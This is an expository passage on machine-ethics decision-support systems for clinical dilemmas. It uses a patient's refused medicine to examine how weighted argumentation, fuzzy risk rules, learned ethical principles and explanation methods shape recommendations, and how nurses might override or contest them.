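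The risk figure comes from a system described in Dyoub and Lisi's *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*. The system uses fuzzy logic, in which a reading can partly fit more than one label, such as "medium" and "high". At a periodic check-up, a doctor rates the severity of the patient's illness from 0 to 10. The care robot talks to the patient, observes movements and facial expressions, and rates the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. The program calculates how well each rating fits each of five labels and applies rules such as "if severity is medium and mental condition is good, the risk is medium". It then averages the possible risk values, weighting each by how well it fits the result. In the paper's example, a severity of 3.5 and a mental rating of 2 give a risk of 35%.

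When severity is high, the rules rate the risk as very high if the patient's mental condition is average, only high if it is bad, and very high again if it is very bad. Dyoub and Lisi give no reason for the dip, which looks like a mistake. When the risk and the refusal are closely balanced, the dip could reverse the advice. The program would then be less likely to recommend the medicine even though the patient's mental condition had worsened.

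The robot's rating is also the least reliable input. A patient who frowns because the room is cold might get a worse rating than one who has just had a visitor. A hospital could test whether such errors matter by changing each input slightly and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, "slightly recommended" is too strong, and the screen should probably report that the program cannot rank the two actions.

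### Whether risk and reluctance share a scale

The program compares a risk of physical harm with the strength of a refusal. Both are scored from 0 to 10, but the scores measure different things, and it is hard to say what would make a 7 on one scale less than a 9 on the other.

Suppose a patient refuses the medicine twice and turns away. One nurse rates this a 9, while another reserves 9 for patients who physically resist and rates it a 6. The nurses agree on what they saw, but with a risk of 7, the program recommends withholding the medicine based on the first nurse's rating and giving it based on the second's.

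Weights can have several meanings, and some depend less on a numerical scale than others. Dunne and colleagues discuss three. A weight can be the number of people who voted for an attack, or a measure of how badly two arguments contradict each other. It can also rank the attacks, in which case the absolute numbers don't matter.

The ranking interpretation fits the minimum and maximum well, because these operations use only the order of the weights. Squaring every weight would turn 7 and 9 into 49 and 81 but leave the recommendation unchanged. The interpretation fits addition less well, because sums also depend on the sizes of the weights. In the doctors' graph, ignoring the two weaker attacks discards a total weight of 3, while ignoring the strongest discards 4. Lowering that 4 to 2.5 keeps the three attacks in the same order, but ignoring the two weaker ones then discards more weight than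 ignoring the strongest.

Baldi and colleagues need a single ranking that includes both risk and reluctance, even if a unit of one doesn't equal a unit of the other. The two nurses disagree about that ranking. To rank a risk of 7 below a refusal of 9, someone has to decide that this refusal matters more than this risk, which was the dilemma the program was supposed to help with.

The comparison is easier when both sides involve the same quantity. Dunne and colleagues describe three possible diagnoses, each with its own list of symptoms. One diagnosis has two of its three symptoms strongly present and another has only one of three, so the first attacks the second with weight 2. Both numbers are shares of symptoms, so their ratio is meaningful. Votes would work similarly. If six of ten nurses thought the refusal should prevail and four thought the risk should, both weights would at least be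 counts of nurses.

A more promising reply is to treat a violation of autonomy as a harm too. Dyoub and Lisi list autonomy among the kinds of ethical risk, alongside physical harm, mental harm and loss of privacy, though they calculate only the physical risk in their example. A program could estimate the risk to the patient's health from withholding the medicine and the risk to the patient's autonomy from giving it, put both on a scale from 0% to 100%, and compare them. But the two estimates would still come from separate sets of rules, and someone would have to make sure that "high" meant equally bad in both.

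Dyoub and Lisi (2026), in *fEDM+*, avoid the comparison altogether. They return to the same dilemma with a competent patient and three possible actions: accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Their program does not measure how strongly the patient refuses. They also set out what three parties would accept at each level of risk:

| Risk | Patient advocate | Hospital ethics board | Clinician |
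|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 50% to just under 60% | Try later | Try later | Try later |
| 60% to 70% | Try later | Try later | Try now |
| Above 70%, up to 80% | Try later | Try now | Try now |
| Above 80% | Try now | Try now | Try now |

The parties also rank the principles differently. The advocate puts autonomy first, the clinician puts avoiding harm first and the board puts beneficence first. In one test case with a risk of 63.1%, the program recommended trying again now. The clinician agreed, but the advocate and the board wanted to wait. By the paper's own measure, the program did not agree closely enough with any of the three. Its agreement with the clinician was 0.81, and the clinician required 0.85. To improve the scores, the paper proposes raising the certainty factors of some rules, which represent how confident the program should be in each rule.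 This would bring the output closer to what the parties expect, but it would not show that the new numbers are more accurate.

Unlike a single pair of weights, the table lets a nurse see where people disagree. At Baldi and colleagues' risk of 70%, only the clinician would try again at once, while at their other figure of 95%, all three would. Everyone agrees below 60% and above 80%, so the choice of party matters only between those risks. The drawback is that a mild refusal and a fierce one get the same answer if the risks are equal. None of the three actions forces the medicine on the patient, which makes agreement easier than it would be for Baldi and colleagues' choice between giving and withholding.

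The best defence of putting risk and reluctance on one scale is that the nurse has to choose anyway. Whoever withholds the medicine has in effect treated the refusal as more important than the risk, and a written number lets other people see and question that judgment. This is a good reason to record the two figures, but a weaker one to let their difference decide the recommendation, because a nurse who disagrees with the rating has no independent measure to appeal to. Baldi and colleagues also describe a more modest use, in which the user looks at the weighted extensions and decides how serious a violation to accept. For that purpose, the screen could show the risk and the refusal side by side without a recommendation.

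### Reduced capacity and the weight of a refusal

Because the patient's mental condition affects only the risk figure, the refusal stays at 9 however confused the patient is. Capacity can still affect the advice for some patients, since a higher risk favors giving the medicine. In Dyoub and Lisi's rules, a moderately ill patient has a medium risk if their mental condition is good and a high risk if it is only average. A confused patient might therefore get the medicine when a lucid one would not.

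But the effect disappears for the most seriously ill patients, for whom a wrong answer about capacity could do the most damage. When severity is very high, the rules set the risk to very high whatever the patient's mental condition. Two such patients who refuse equally strongly get the same recommendation, even if one thinks the nurse is a burglar and the other has calmly explained the decision.

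The mental rating's effect on risk can also count against a patient whose refusal deserves full weight. The mental scale in the original system runs from lucid to depressed, and Dyoub and Lisi describe the patient as a competent adult. A person with a low mood can still fully understand a treatment. Yet a low mood would raise this patient's risk figure, making it easier for the program to recommend giving the medicine against the patient's wishes. It made sense not to discount the refusal in the original example, because the patient was competent. The problem arose when Baldi and colleagues described the same kind of rating as reduced mental capacity but left the calculation unchanged.

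The program needs an argument about capacity that applies directly to the refusal. Until it has one, the nurse must correct for confusion by hand, which is difficult because a displayed risk of 7 may already include the confusion or may come entirely from the physical illness. A nurse who sees only the 7 could count the confusion twice, or leave it out, assuming the program had accounted for it.

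## Where the weights come from and what verdicts they allow

Baldi and colleagues assumed that the risk weighs 7 and the refusal 9. A hospital that wanted to use their program would need a source for these numbers, or at least for a ranking of the duties behind them. Researchers have tried learning them from cases that ethicists have judged, collecting rules from the people a system affects, and combining several moral theories. In each approach, people make ethical choices long before a nurse sees a recommendation.

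### Learning from judged cases

In *MedEthEx*, Anderson and colleagues used machine learning to derive their program's rule from ethicists' verdicts on cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* states the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. Under this rule, the nurse in the refused-medicine case should probably try again, because the patient is severely ill and has reduced capacity. The nurse still has to judge how autonomous the refusal is and how bad the consequences would be. But nobody has to compare a 7 with a 9, because the ethicists' verdicts already determine how much harm justifies a challenge.

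GenEth, a later program by Anderson and Anderson, applies the approach to other kinds of dilemma. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) describes how it works. Experts choose the features that matter ethically in some area and say which action is right in each of a set of dilemmas. Each action gets a whole number, usually from −2 to 2, for how far it promotes or violates each feature. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, to find roughly the most general principle that the verdicts support.

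Suppose the features are preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Action A scores 1 and −1, action B scores −1 and 2, and the ethicists choose B. B is two points lower than A on preventing harm and three points higher on respecting autonomy. The verdict clearly covers any case where the gain in autonomy is at least as large and the loss in harm prevention is no larger. It doesn't settle cases where autonomy gains only two points, but a search for the most general principle can extend the rule to such a case even though no ethicist has judged it.

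Inductive logic programming also needs consistent examples, so someone has to remove contradictions before the learning starts. If half the experts would give the medicine and half would withhold it, that person must pick a side or drop the case. A nurse is most likely to want to override the program in such cases, but the finished principle doesn't record that the experts disagreed.

Alcaraz and colleagues' own method allows contradictory verdicts. It treats a reason as a weighted fact that counts for or against an action. Other facts can change that weight: an attenuator reduces it, an amplifier increases it and an undercutter cancels it. Baldi and colleagues' program lacks these modifiers. With them, a patient's confusion could directly reduce the weight of the refusal, and severe delirium could cancel it.

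Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for reducing a weight when an attenuator is present. Suppose the refusal starts at 9, the risk is 7 and mild confusion is an attenuator of weight 1. The additive formula subtracts, which leaves the refusal at 9 − 1 = 8, above the risk, so the program recommends withholding the medicine. The other three formulas divide by one plus the attenuator's weight, which leaves the refusal at 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5, below the risk, so the program recommends giving it. In the researchers' tests, the choice of formula made only a small difference to accuracy, presumably because the learned weights adjust to the formula. Weights that a person types in, as in this example, don't adjust, so the choice of formula can reverse the recommendation.

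The program learns the weights with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with ten sets of weights and scores each set by how many training cases it gets right. It keeps some of the better sets, mixes others to make new ones, changes a weight at random in each new set, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs with hidden weights, not on cases judged by ethicists. They trained it on 200 cases and checked its predictions on 300 others. With 50 considerations, the additive formula predicted about 90% of the verdicts. Accuracy stayed above 90% with every formula even when the researchers replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones, which they took as a sign that the method suits real data. That seems too optimistic, because ethicists' errors may not be random. A panel might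 consistently give too little weight to refusals by confused patients, and the algorithm would then learn to do the same.

In another test, Alcaraz and colleagues skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight. The program still got between 62% and 73% of the verdicts right, depending on the formula. On these random graphs at least, most of the accuracy came from knowing which facts count for or against which option. Experts have to supply that knowledge because the algorithm does not learn it, so they may influence the advice more when they draw the graph than when they judge the cases.

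### A system trained on clinical cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a system that advises on whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), it was trained on 69 complex cases that had gone before clinical ethics committees and then appeared in the medical ethics literature. The inputs include how likely the treatment is to help or harm, the patient's age and decision-making capacity, how much risk the patient will accept, whether the patient puts length or quality of life first, and whether an advance directive applies.

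METHAD processes these inputs with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node holds a value and weighted links let one node raise or lower another's value. Some nodes stand for facts about the patient and others for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. According to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, the output is a number from 0 (against the treatment) to 1 (in favor).

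Capacity is a separate input, so the system can in principle treat a confused refusal differently from a lucid one. The people who resolved the published cases made the ethical choices, along with whoever turned each case history into numbers. A committee may have spent an hour discussing whether a patient understood the treatment, and someone then had to enter the result as a single value for capacity.

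The tests compared METHAD's output with experts' judgments, and *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) notes that Meier and colleagues reported some success. *METHAD* (IEAI, 2024), the project page of an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes test cases from situations where people already agree on which resolutions are permissible. Such cases are a sensible place to start because they provide a right answer to compare with. But agreement on them measures how well a system reproduces a consensus, and a nurse considering an override often has no consensus to follow.

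A middling output is also hard to interpret. A score of 0.5 might mean that the considerations for and against treatment are equally strong, or that either course would be fine. A doctor should probably think harder in the first case but can go with the patient's preference in the second.

### Rules from stakeholders and rankings of theories

In *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), manufacturers, regulators, users and other stakeholders each supply norms in advance instead of verdicts, because nobody can consult them on every decision. Some norms state what to do in a situation, and others state what counts as that situation. If every stakeholder's norms favor the same option, the program recommends it. For example, when a hospital's building system detects smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station, everyone's norms may favor the alarm.

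When no option satisfies everyone, the program tries three methods in turn. It first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already resolve the conflict. If not, it combines their norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder had alone. Suppose the hospital's norms say to respect a refusal unless the patient lacks competence, and the doctors' norms say a delirious patient lacks competence. Together, these norms justify discounting a delirious patient's refusal, which neither set justifies alone.

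As a last resort, the program applies rules that rank the stakeholders according to the context, though ties can remain even then. These rules might put the patient's representative first for routine medicine and the doctor first in an emergency. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a fixed order in which, say, the law always prevails over the user. But whoever writes the ranking rules has the final say whenever the stakeholders' own norms fail to settle the matter.

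*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that combines whole moral theories. It adapts a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a choice by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. For every outcome, the program builds an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. That argument fails if another action could have avoided breaking some principle and was less likely to break it. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments hold, then picks the action with the highest total.

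In an example from Kolker and colleagues, a student starts revising the night before a test, and a university library's software could recommend the book that all the other students borrowed. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would misuse the other students' data. If passing is all that matters, the program recommends the book. If the program also includes a rule against misusing data, recommending the book scores 0 because every outcome breaks the rule. Making no recommendation scores 0.3, the student's chance of passing anyway, so the program chooses that instead. Kolker and colleagues concede that combining incompatible theories can produce the "worst of both worlds".

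The same calculation can be applied to the refused medicine. Suppose one theory forbids giving medicine to anyone who refuses it, and the other counts only the patient's health. Every outcome of giving the medicine breaks the rule, so giving it scores 0. Withholding it scores 0.3 if the risk is 70% and 0.05 if the risk is 95%. Withholding therefore scores higher at both risks, whereas Baldi and colleagues' program would switch to giving the medicine at 95%. When the theories have equal standing, an absolute rule in one of them works like an infinite weight, even though nobody entered one.

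*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that handles sequences of actions and has stakeholders choose and rank the theories, with ties allowed. In its variant of the lost-insulin story, Hal can take insulin from his neighbor Carla's house or wait two hours for a delivery. Each hour of waiting carries a 60% chance of death, so he has a 16% chance of surviving until the delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, he has a 75% chance of surviving, but Carla has a 25% chance of dying. With each death counted as −10, the expected value is −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting the full two hours. A utilitarian would take the insulin, while someone with a strict duty not to steal would wait.

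The ranking determines which view prevails. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with a method by Ecoffet and Lehman, which gives each theory a degree of belief and lets the theories vote. Under voting, a theory that people think is probably wrong can still affect the outcome, whereas under a strict ranking it can do so only if the theories above it leave the matter open. Planning over several steps would let a program consider respecting a refusal now and asking again later.

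### What is permitted and what is required

A program that always names one best action leaves out whether the other actions would have been acceptable. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) separates what is permissible from what is best, using a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's call or recharge its battery. Ranked principles first remove any impermissible option. If the call is urgent, the robot must answer it. If the task is minor and the battery would not last for the job and the trip back, the robot must recharge. Otherwise both options are permissible, and a separate step picks the more useful one. A person who overrode the robot at that step would be disputing its estimate of usefulness without violating any of the principles.

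Weights don't provide this distinction automatically. In Alcaraz and colleagues' model, an option is permissible only if no other option has a higher total, so two options are both permissible only when their totals are equal. Withholding the medicine, with a total of 9 against 7, is therefore required, and it would still be required if the totals were 9 and 8.9.

*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker in which each reason has two weights. Its justifying weight is how strongly it tends to make an option permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it tends to make the alternatives impermissible. An option is permissible overall if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the total requiring weight of each alternative.

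The two weights can differ a lot. Self-interest typically justifies an act without requiring it. For example, the prospect of severe burns can make it permissible to stay out of a burning building, but it doesn't make it wrong to go in.

Tucker illustrates this with a problem called Café or Kid. A child is stuck in a burning building. You can save the child and get severely burned, keep a promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand by and watch. Yu and colleagues give these weights:

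| Option | Compared with | Its justifying weight | The alternative's requiring weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Standing by | 25 | 0 | Passes |
| Café | Saving the child | 525 | 100 | Passes |
| Saving the child | Café | 100 | 25 | Passes |
| Saving the child | Standing by | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| Standing by | Café | 0 | 25 | Fails |
| Standing by | Saving the child | 500 | 100 | Passes |

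Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. It supports going to the café and standing by equally, so it doesn't count in a comparison of the two. Going to the café therefore has a justifying weight of 525 against saving the child but only 25, from the promise, against standing by.

Saving the child and going to the café are both permissible, but standing by is not. This is a little strange, because standing by is permissible when compared with saving the child and fails only against going to the café, so it would become permissible if the friend cancelled. A defender of the theory can reply that the danger of burns excuses a person from entering the building but doesn't excuse breaking a promise that is safe to keep. Readers who think that anyone who can save the child must do so would need to raise the requiring weight for the rescue above 525, which would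 make both going to the café and standing by impermissible.

For overrides, whether an option is permissible matters more than where it ranks. If a program recommends one permissible option and a person chooses another permissible one, the person breaches no duty. Someone who chooses an impermissible option needs a justification, such as a fact the program lacked or a wrong weight. The label "best action" can be used whether or not the other options are permissible, so a person who reads it can't tell whether choosing differently would be wrong or only a matter of preference.

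Forcing a single answer can also produce odd advice. Yu and colleagues suggest a way to choose among permissible options, since a judge, for example, has to decide. In their invented custody case, the child's bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have weights of 6 and 2. Awarding custody to either parent is permissible. Subtracting the other side's requiring weight from each justifying weight gives 7 − 2 = 5 for the father and 6 − 3 = 3 for the mother, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the father should get custody, even though choosing the mother would still be permissible.

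They don't apply this step to Café or Kid, but doing so gives meeting the friend at the café a score of 525 − 100 = 425 and saving the child a score of 100 − 25 = 75. A program that displayed only the higher-scoring option would recommend meeting the friend, and a person who ran into the fire to save the child would count as having overridden it.

In the refused-medicine case, weights of 9 against 7 could make withholding the medicine either required or merely permissible. If each number serves as both the justifying and the requiring weight, giving the medicine fails because 7 is less than 9, so withholding it is required. If the risk instead has a justifying weight of 10 and a requiring weight of 7, giving the medicine passes by 10 to 9 and withholding it passes by 9 to 7, so both are permissible. The nurse can't tell from the word "slightly" which of these holds.

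The weights can also make every option impermissible. Suppose giving the medicine has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 7, while withholding it has weights of 6 and 9. Giving it is impermissible because its justifying weight of 5 is less than the requiring weight of 9 for withholding it. Withholding it is impermissible because 6 is less than 7. A nurse who follows the recommendation then needs a justification just as much as one who rejects it. Baum and colleagues suggest choosing principles that avoid such dilemmas if the robot must never stop operating, but a hospital can't control which problems its patients have.

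The two-weight method needs twice as many numbers, and they are no easier to obtain. Yu and colleagues call their custody weights illustrative, and nobody has measured the justifying and requiring weight of a real refusal. Whoever sets the requiring weight decides which overrides a nurse must justify, and so sets much of the hospital's policy on refusals. A difference of a point or two hardly seems enough to determine whether a nurse may force medicine on someone, and a hospital would probably want to give a competent patient's refusal a requiring weight that no benefit to the patient could match.

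The method is more useful for the gentler options that Baldi and colleagues' code leaves out. A program could classify both accepting the refusal for today and coming back in two hours as permissible, and forcing the medicine as impermissible. A nurse who came back two hours later would then have done nothing wrong, even if the program ranked accepting the refusal slightly higher.

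## Explaining a recommendation and recording an objection to it

A nurse who doubts a recommendation can object to it more precisely if the program shows which arguments led to it and how much each one counted, neither of which the word "slightly" conveys. Much of the research on such explanations uses argument graphs in which arguments can support as well as attack one another. Each argument also has a strength, usually between 0 and 1, so it doesn't have to be either in or out of an extension.

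### How strengths rise and fall

A person or another program gives each argument an initial strength. Attackers lower this strength and supporters raise it, and the result is the argument's final strength. An argument that nothing attacks or supports keeps its initial strength. In a graph without cycles, the program starts with those arguments and works through the rest in order. In a graph with cycles, the program repeats the calculation, and the strengths may never settle.

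DF-QuAD is the formula that turned 0.9 against 0.7 into about 0.73 against 0.19 when the two principles attacked each other. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, give the full rule, including supporters. If an argument's attackers have final strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ).

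The same formula gives the combined strength s of the supporters. An argument without attackers has a = 0, and one without supporters has s = 0. If the argument's initial strength is b, its final strength is:

- b, if a = s;
- b − b(a − s), if a is greater than s;
- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is greater than a.

Suppose the refusal starts with a strength of 0.9. The argument that the notes record confusion attacks it with a strength of 0.8. Two arguments support it. The patient's daughter says the patient has turned down this medicine for years (0.5), and yesterday the patient gave the same reason for refusing (0.4). Their combined support is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The attack is stronger by 0.1, so the refusal ends at 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81, still above the risk of 0.7.

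Without the supporters, the refusal would end at 0.18, and the program would recommend giving the medicine. With only one supporter, the refusal would still end below 0.7, at 0.63 with the daughter's report or 0.54 with yesterday's reason. The advice therefore depends on whether somebody rang the daughter and whether somebody wrote down what the patient said.

### Traces and scores

The simplest explanation is a trace, which lists the steps that led to the result. In an argument graph, the trace lists the attacks on the recommended action and the arguments that defend it. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives similar explanations for an eldercare robot's choices. The robot checks ten true-or-false facts, such as whether the patient has refused medication. It then scores six possible actions on seven duties and sorts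 them using a principle learned from ethicists' verdicts. The robot could not explain its choices because the relevant knowledge was in a decision tree and a learned rule. The paper translates this knowledge into assumption-based argumentation, so that the accepted and rejected arguments explain why the robot chose one action over the others.

They also cite earlier experiments in which justifications (the reasons behind the steps) changed users' attitudes to a system more than traces did. But a change in attitude may not mean a better decision.

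For the refused medicine, one trace leads to withholding the medicine and an equally good one leads to giving it. Neither explains the word "slightly", because Baldi and colleagues compare 9 with 7 only after the argumentation ends. A trace without this comparison would show the reasoning for each option but not why one was recommended.

Attribution scores put a number on each argument's influence. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe scores of two kinds. One is a slope, which measures how fast the final strength of the argument in question changes as another argument's initial strength changes. The other uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, a program adds the attacks and supports in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the result when it joins, and averages the changes. For the refusal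 that ended at 0.81, the scores are:

| Argument | Strength | Slope | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes record confusion | 0.8 | −0.90 | −0.41 |
| The daughter reports years of refusals | 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| The patient gave the same reason yesterday | 0.4 | +0.45 | +0.14 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.09 (allowing for rounding), the total change from 0.9 to 0.81. A nurse can use them to see how the program arrived at its figure, and can use the slopes to see what would happen if a figure were slightly wrong.

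Slopes can mislead when the error is larger. If the daughter's report had a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the combined support would be 0.82 and would exceed the attack. The slope for confusion would then shrink from −0.90 to −0.10. A screen that showed only the −0.90 would make the confusion look more decisive than it is. The slope also jumps when attack and support are exactly equal, unless the initial strength is 0.5 or the slope is 0 on both sides, so Yin and colleagues are not quite right that DF-QuAD always has a well-defined slope in graphs without cycles.

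### Changes that would reverse the advice

A nurse may care less about how much each argument counted than about what would have to be different for the program to recommend something else. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of explanation. Someone first specifies the ranking of final strengths they want and which arguments' initial strengths may change. A strength change explanation is a set of new initial strengths for some of those arguments that produces that ranking.

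The size of an explanation is the sum of the absolute values of its changes. An explanation is optimal if no other is smaller, and ε-approximate if no other is smaller by more than ε. In the refused-medicine case, giving the medicine comes out ahead if we raise the risk by just over 0.2, lower the refusal by just over 0.2, or do both by just over 0.1. No explanation here is optimal, because the size can get as close as we like to 0.2 without reaching it. For example, raising the risk by 0.21 works, but so does raising it by 0.201 or 0.2001.

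No explanation exists for a ranking if two arguments are in the wrong order and no adjustable argument has a path to either of them. For example, a hospital might let nurses edit only the argument about confusion in a graph where confusion affects neither action. Under DF-QuAD and similar rules, changes to other arguments also cannot reverse the order of two arguments that have the same attackers and supporters if their own initial strengths are fixed. Strengthening the shared attackers can weaken both arguments, but it cannot put the weaker one ahead.

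In other cases, Kampik and colleagues prove that an explanation must exist. The simplest case is when every argument in the ranking is adjustable and has no attackers or supporters, since a person can then set the strengths directly. This covers the comparison of 0.9 with 0.7.

For larger graphs, they tested a search program. It changes each adjustable strength a little, measures whether the arguments move closer to the wanted order, and then shifts all the strengths in the helpful direction, for up to 100 rounds. The test graphs were random and arranged in layers, and the aim was to put the arguments in the last layer in a given order. The table shows how often the search succeeded in 100 graphs of each shape:

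| Arguments in each layer | Only the first layer adjustable | Only the middle layers adjustable | All layers adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

Ordering eight arguments is much harder than ordering three because there are 40,320 possible orders of eight and only six of three. When the search fails, nobody can tell whether an explanation doesn't exist or the program missed it. The one failure in the last column disappeared when the researchers allowed 1,000 rounds.

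The search penalises arguments for being in the wrong order but not for moving far from their initial strengths. In the successful runs that adjusted only the middle layers, the average change per argument ranged from 0.08 to 0.39, depending on the shape of the graph. An explanation that alters dozens of strengths gives a nurse little to check. "The advice would change if the risk were above 0.9" is far more useful, because the nurse can look at the patient and the chart and decide whether the risk is that high.

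### Changing weights to get the wanted answer

Yin and colleagues change the weights on the attacks and supports and leave the initial strengths alone. An argument's initial strength represents how far someone believes it, while the weight on an attack represents how relevant the attacking argument is to the one it attacks. The program multiplies the attacker's strength by this weight before combining it with the others. In the refused-medicine case, a nurse may be sure that the patient is confused about what day it is but think that this has little to do with the refusal.

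The task is to find weights that give a chosen argument a chosen final strength. Setting every support to 1 and every attack to 0 gives the highest strength. Setting the attacks on the chosen argument to 1 and the supports for it to 0, while making its attackers as strong as possible, gives the lowest. Under DF-QuAD and the other rules used, each strength in between can be reached with some set of weights.

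To find the weights, the program raises each one by 0.00001 and records how much the final strength changes. It then moves every weight in proportion to its effect, keeping them all between 0 and 1. It repeats this process until the final strength is within 0.01 of the target or it has done 1,000 rounds. If it hasn't reached the target by then, it starts again from different weights.

The program reached the target strength in every graph the researchers tried. Some were random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, and others were layered graphs with up to 904 attacks and supports. The slowest group of graphs took 12.5 seconds on average. In the random graphs, the target was always midway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, which is probably easier to reach than a target near either end. The researchers left user testing for future work.

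In the paper's opening example, a film has a score of 0.827 and a user wants it to be 0.3. Removing the support from the acting, the film's most influential quality, lowers the score only to 0.802, and from the figures given, no choice of weights can bring it below about 0.77. A user who wants 0.3 is therefore disputing the film's initial score, which these weights cannot change.

The same method applies to a simple graph in which confusion, with an initial strength of 0.8, attacks a refusal with an initial strength of 0.9. If the attack has weight w, DF-QuAD gives the refusal a final strength of 0.9(1 − 0.8w), which falls below the risk's strength of 0.7 when w is more than about 0.28. This threshold is artificial, but it lets a nurse replace a vague disagreement with the fairly narrow question of whether the confusion is at least that relevant to the refusal.

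Working backwards from the wanted answer looks suspicious because the method would produce weights for a bad answer just as easily. Its perfect success rate is therefore no evidence that the people who asked for the targets were right. If a nurse decides to give the medicine and then raises the risk to 0.91 because that figure is needed to justify the decision, the new figure is a rationalisation.

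The defence is that verdicts on cases are evidence about weights. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth also worked backwards, from ethicists' verdicts to a principle. But GenEth had to fit many verdicts at once, and a single verdict is consistent with many sets of weights. The nurse's wish to give the medicine doesn't show whether the risk was given too little weight or the refusal too much.

A change is better described as a correction if the nurse has a reason for it that is independent of the result. For example, a new symptom would justify rating the risk higher even if the program had already recommended the medicine. The hospital can also run the new weights on earlier patients and see whether the advice still looks sensible, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the recommendation to rate the risk. Yin and colleagues propose studying how to adjust weights to meet several targets together, which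 would make it harder to rationalise one case.

### Four kinds of override

Someone who gives the medicine against the recommendation may disagree with it in any of several ways. The table below sorts these disagreements using only addition and subtraction. The classification is this reference's own, not Baldi and colleagues'.

| Kind of override | What the nurse disputes | Refusal against risk | What a colleague could check |
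|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another extension | Which principle should prevail | 0.9 against 0.7 | Whether hospital policy allows that priority |
| Changing a weight | How high the risk or the refusal is | 0.9 against more than 0.9 | The chart and the patient's symptoms |
| Adding an argument | Whether the program left something out | 0.1 against 0.7 | An assessment of the patient's capacity |
| Rejecting the model | The rules, the options or the scale | No useful figures | Whether the program missed a better option |

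Adding an argument has the largest effect. Baldi and colleagues rate the patient's reduced mental capacity at 0.8. If the nurse adds this as an attack on the refusal, subtracting it from the refusal's 0.9 leaves 0.1, and the program recommends giving the medicine by a wide margin. But the 0.8 is already an input to the risk estimate, so the nurse would be counting it twice. That probably doesn't matter here, since the risk would have to fall from 0.7 to below 0.1 to restore the original advice. With a milder rating of 0.3, the refusal would be 0.6, and removing the double counting from the risk could easily reverse the result. The subtraction also assumes that a point of incapacity cancels a point of refusal, which nobody has shown.

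The nurse who plans to come back at two o'clock rejects the model because the program doesn't include that option. A nurse who thinks risk and reluctance can't be measured on the same scale also rejects it. Changing a weight to get this nurse's preferred answer would wrongly record a disagreement about the weight.

Overriding a recommendation is also different from contesting it, which means identifying something in the program's reasoning that should change. Someone who chooses another extension overrides the recommendation without contesting the reasoning behind it. A nurse can withhold the medicine as recommended and still report that the program did not account for the patient's confusion.

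The distinction affects what a hospital should record, whatever the law requires. Suppose the nurse adds the argument about capacity and runs the program again, and it now recommends giving the medicine. If the log keeps only the latest output, the nurse will appear to have followed the program's advice. The record should include the original recommendation, the nurse's change, the reason for it and the time.

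If the record shows only that the nurse gave the medicine, it says very little about the nurse's preferences. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, study when a ranking of arguments could explain a given outcome. They start with a graph in which someone has marked each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. In one version of the problem, an attack reverses direction if the attacker ranks below its target. Some ranking then explains the marks if and only if three conditions hold:

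1. No attack links two accepted arguments, or an accepted argument and an undecided one.
2. Every rejected argument attacks an accepted one or is attacked by one.
3. Every connected group of undecided arguments contains a circle of attacks.

A program can check these conditions quickly. In the refused-medicine case, some ranking can explain accepting the argument for giving the medicine and rejecting the one for withholding it, doing the reverse, or leaving both undecided. No ranking can explain accepting both. If the nurse accepts the argument for giving the medicine, we can infer only that the nurse does not rank the argument for withholding it higher, because a tie allows either choice. Even this inference assumes that the nurse accepts the graph, and a nurse who gave the medicine because of the patient's confusion does not.

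### One patient or every patient

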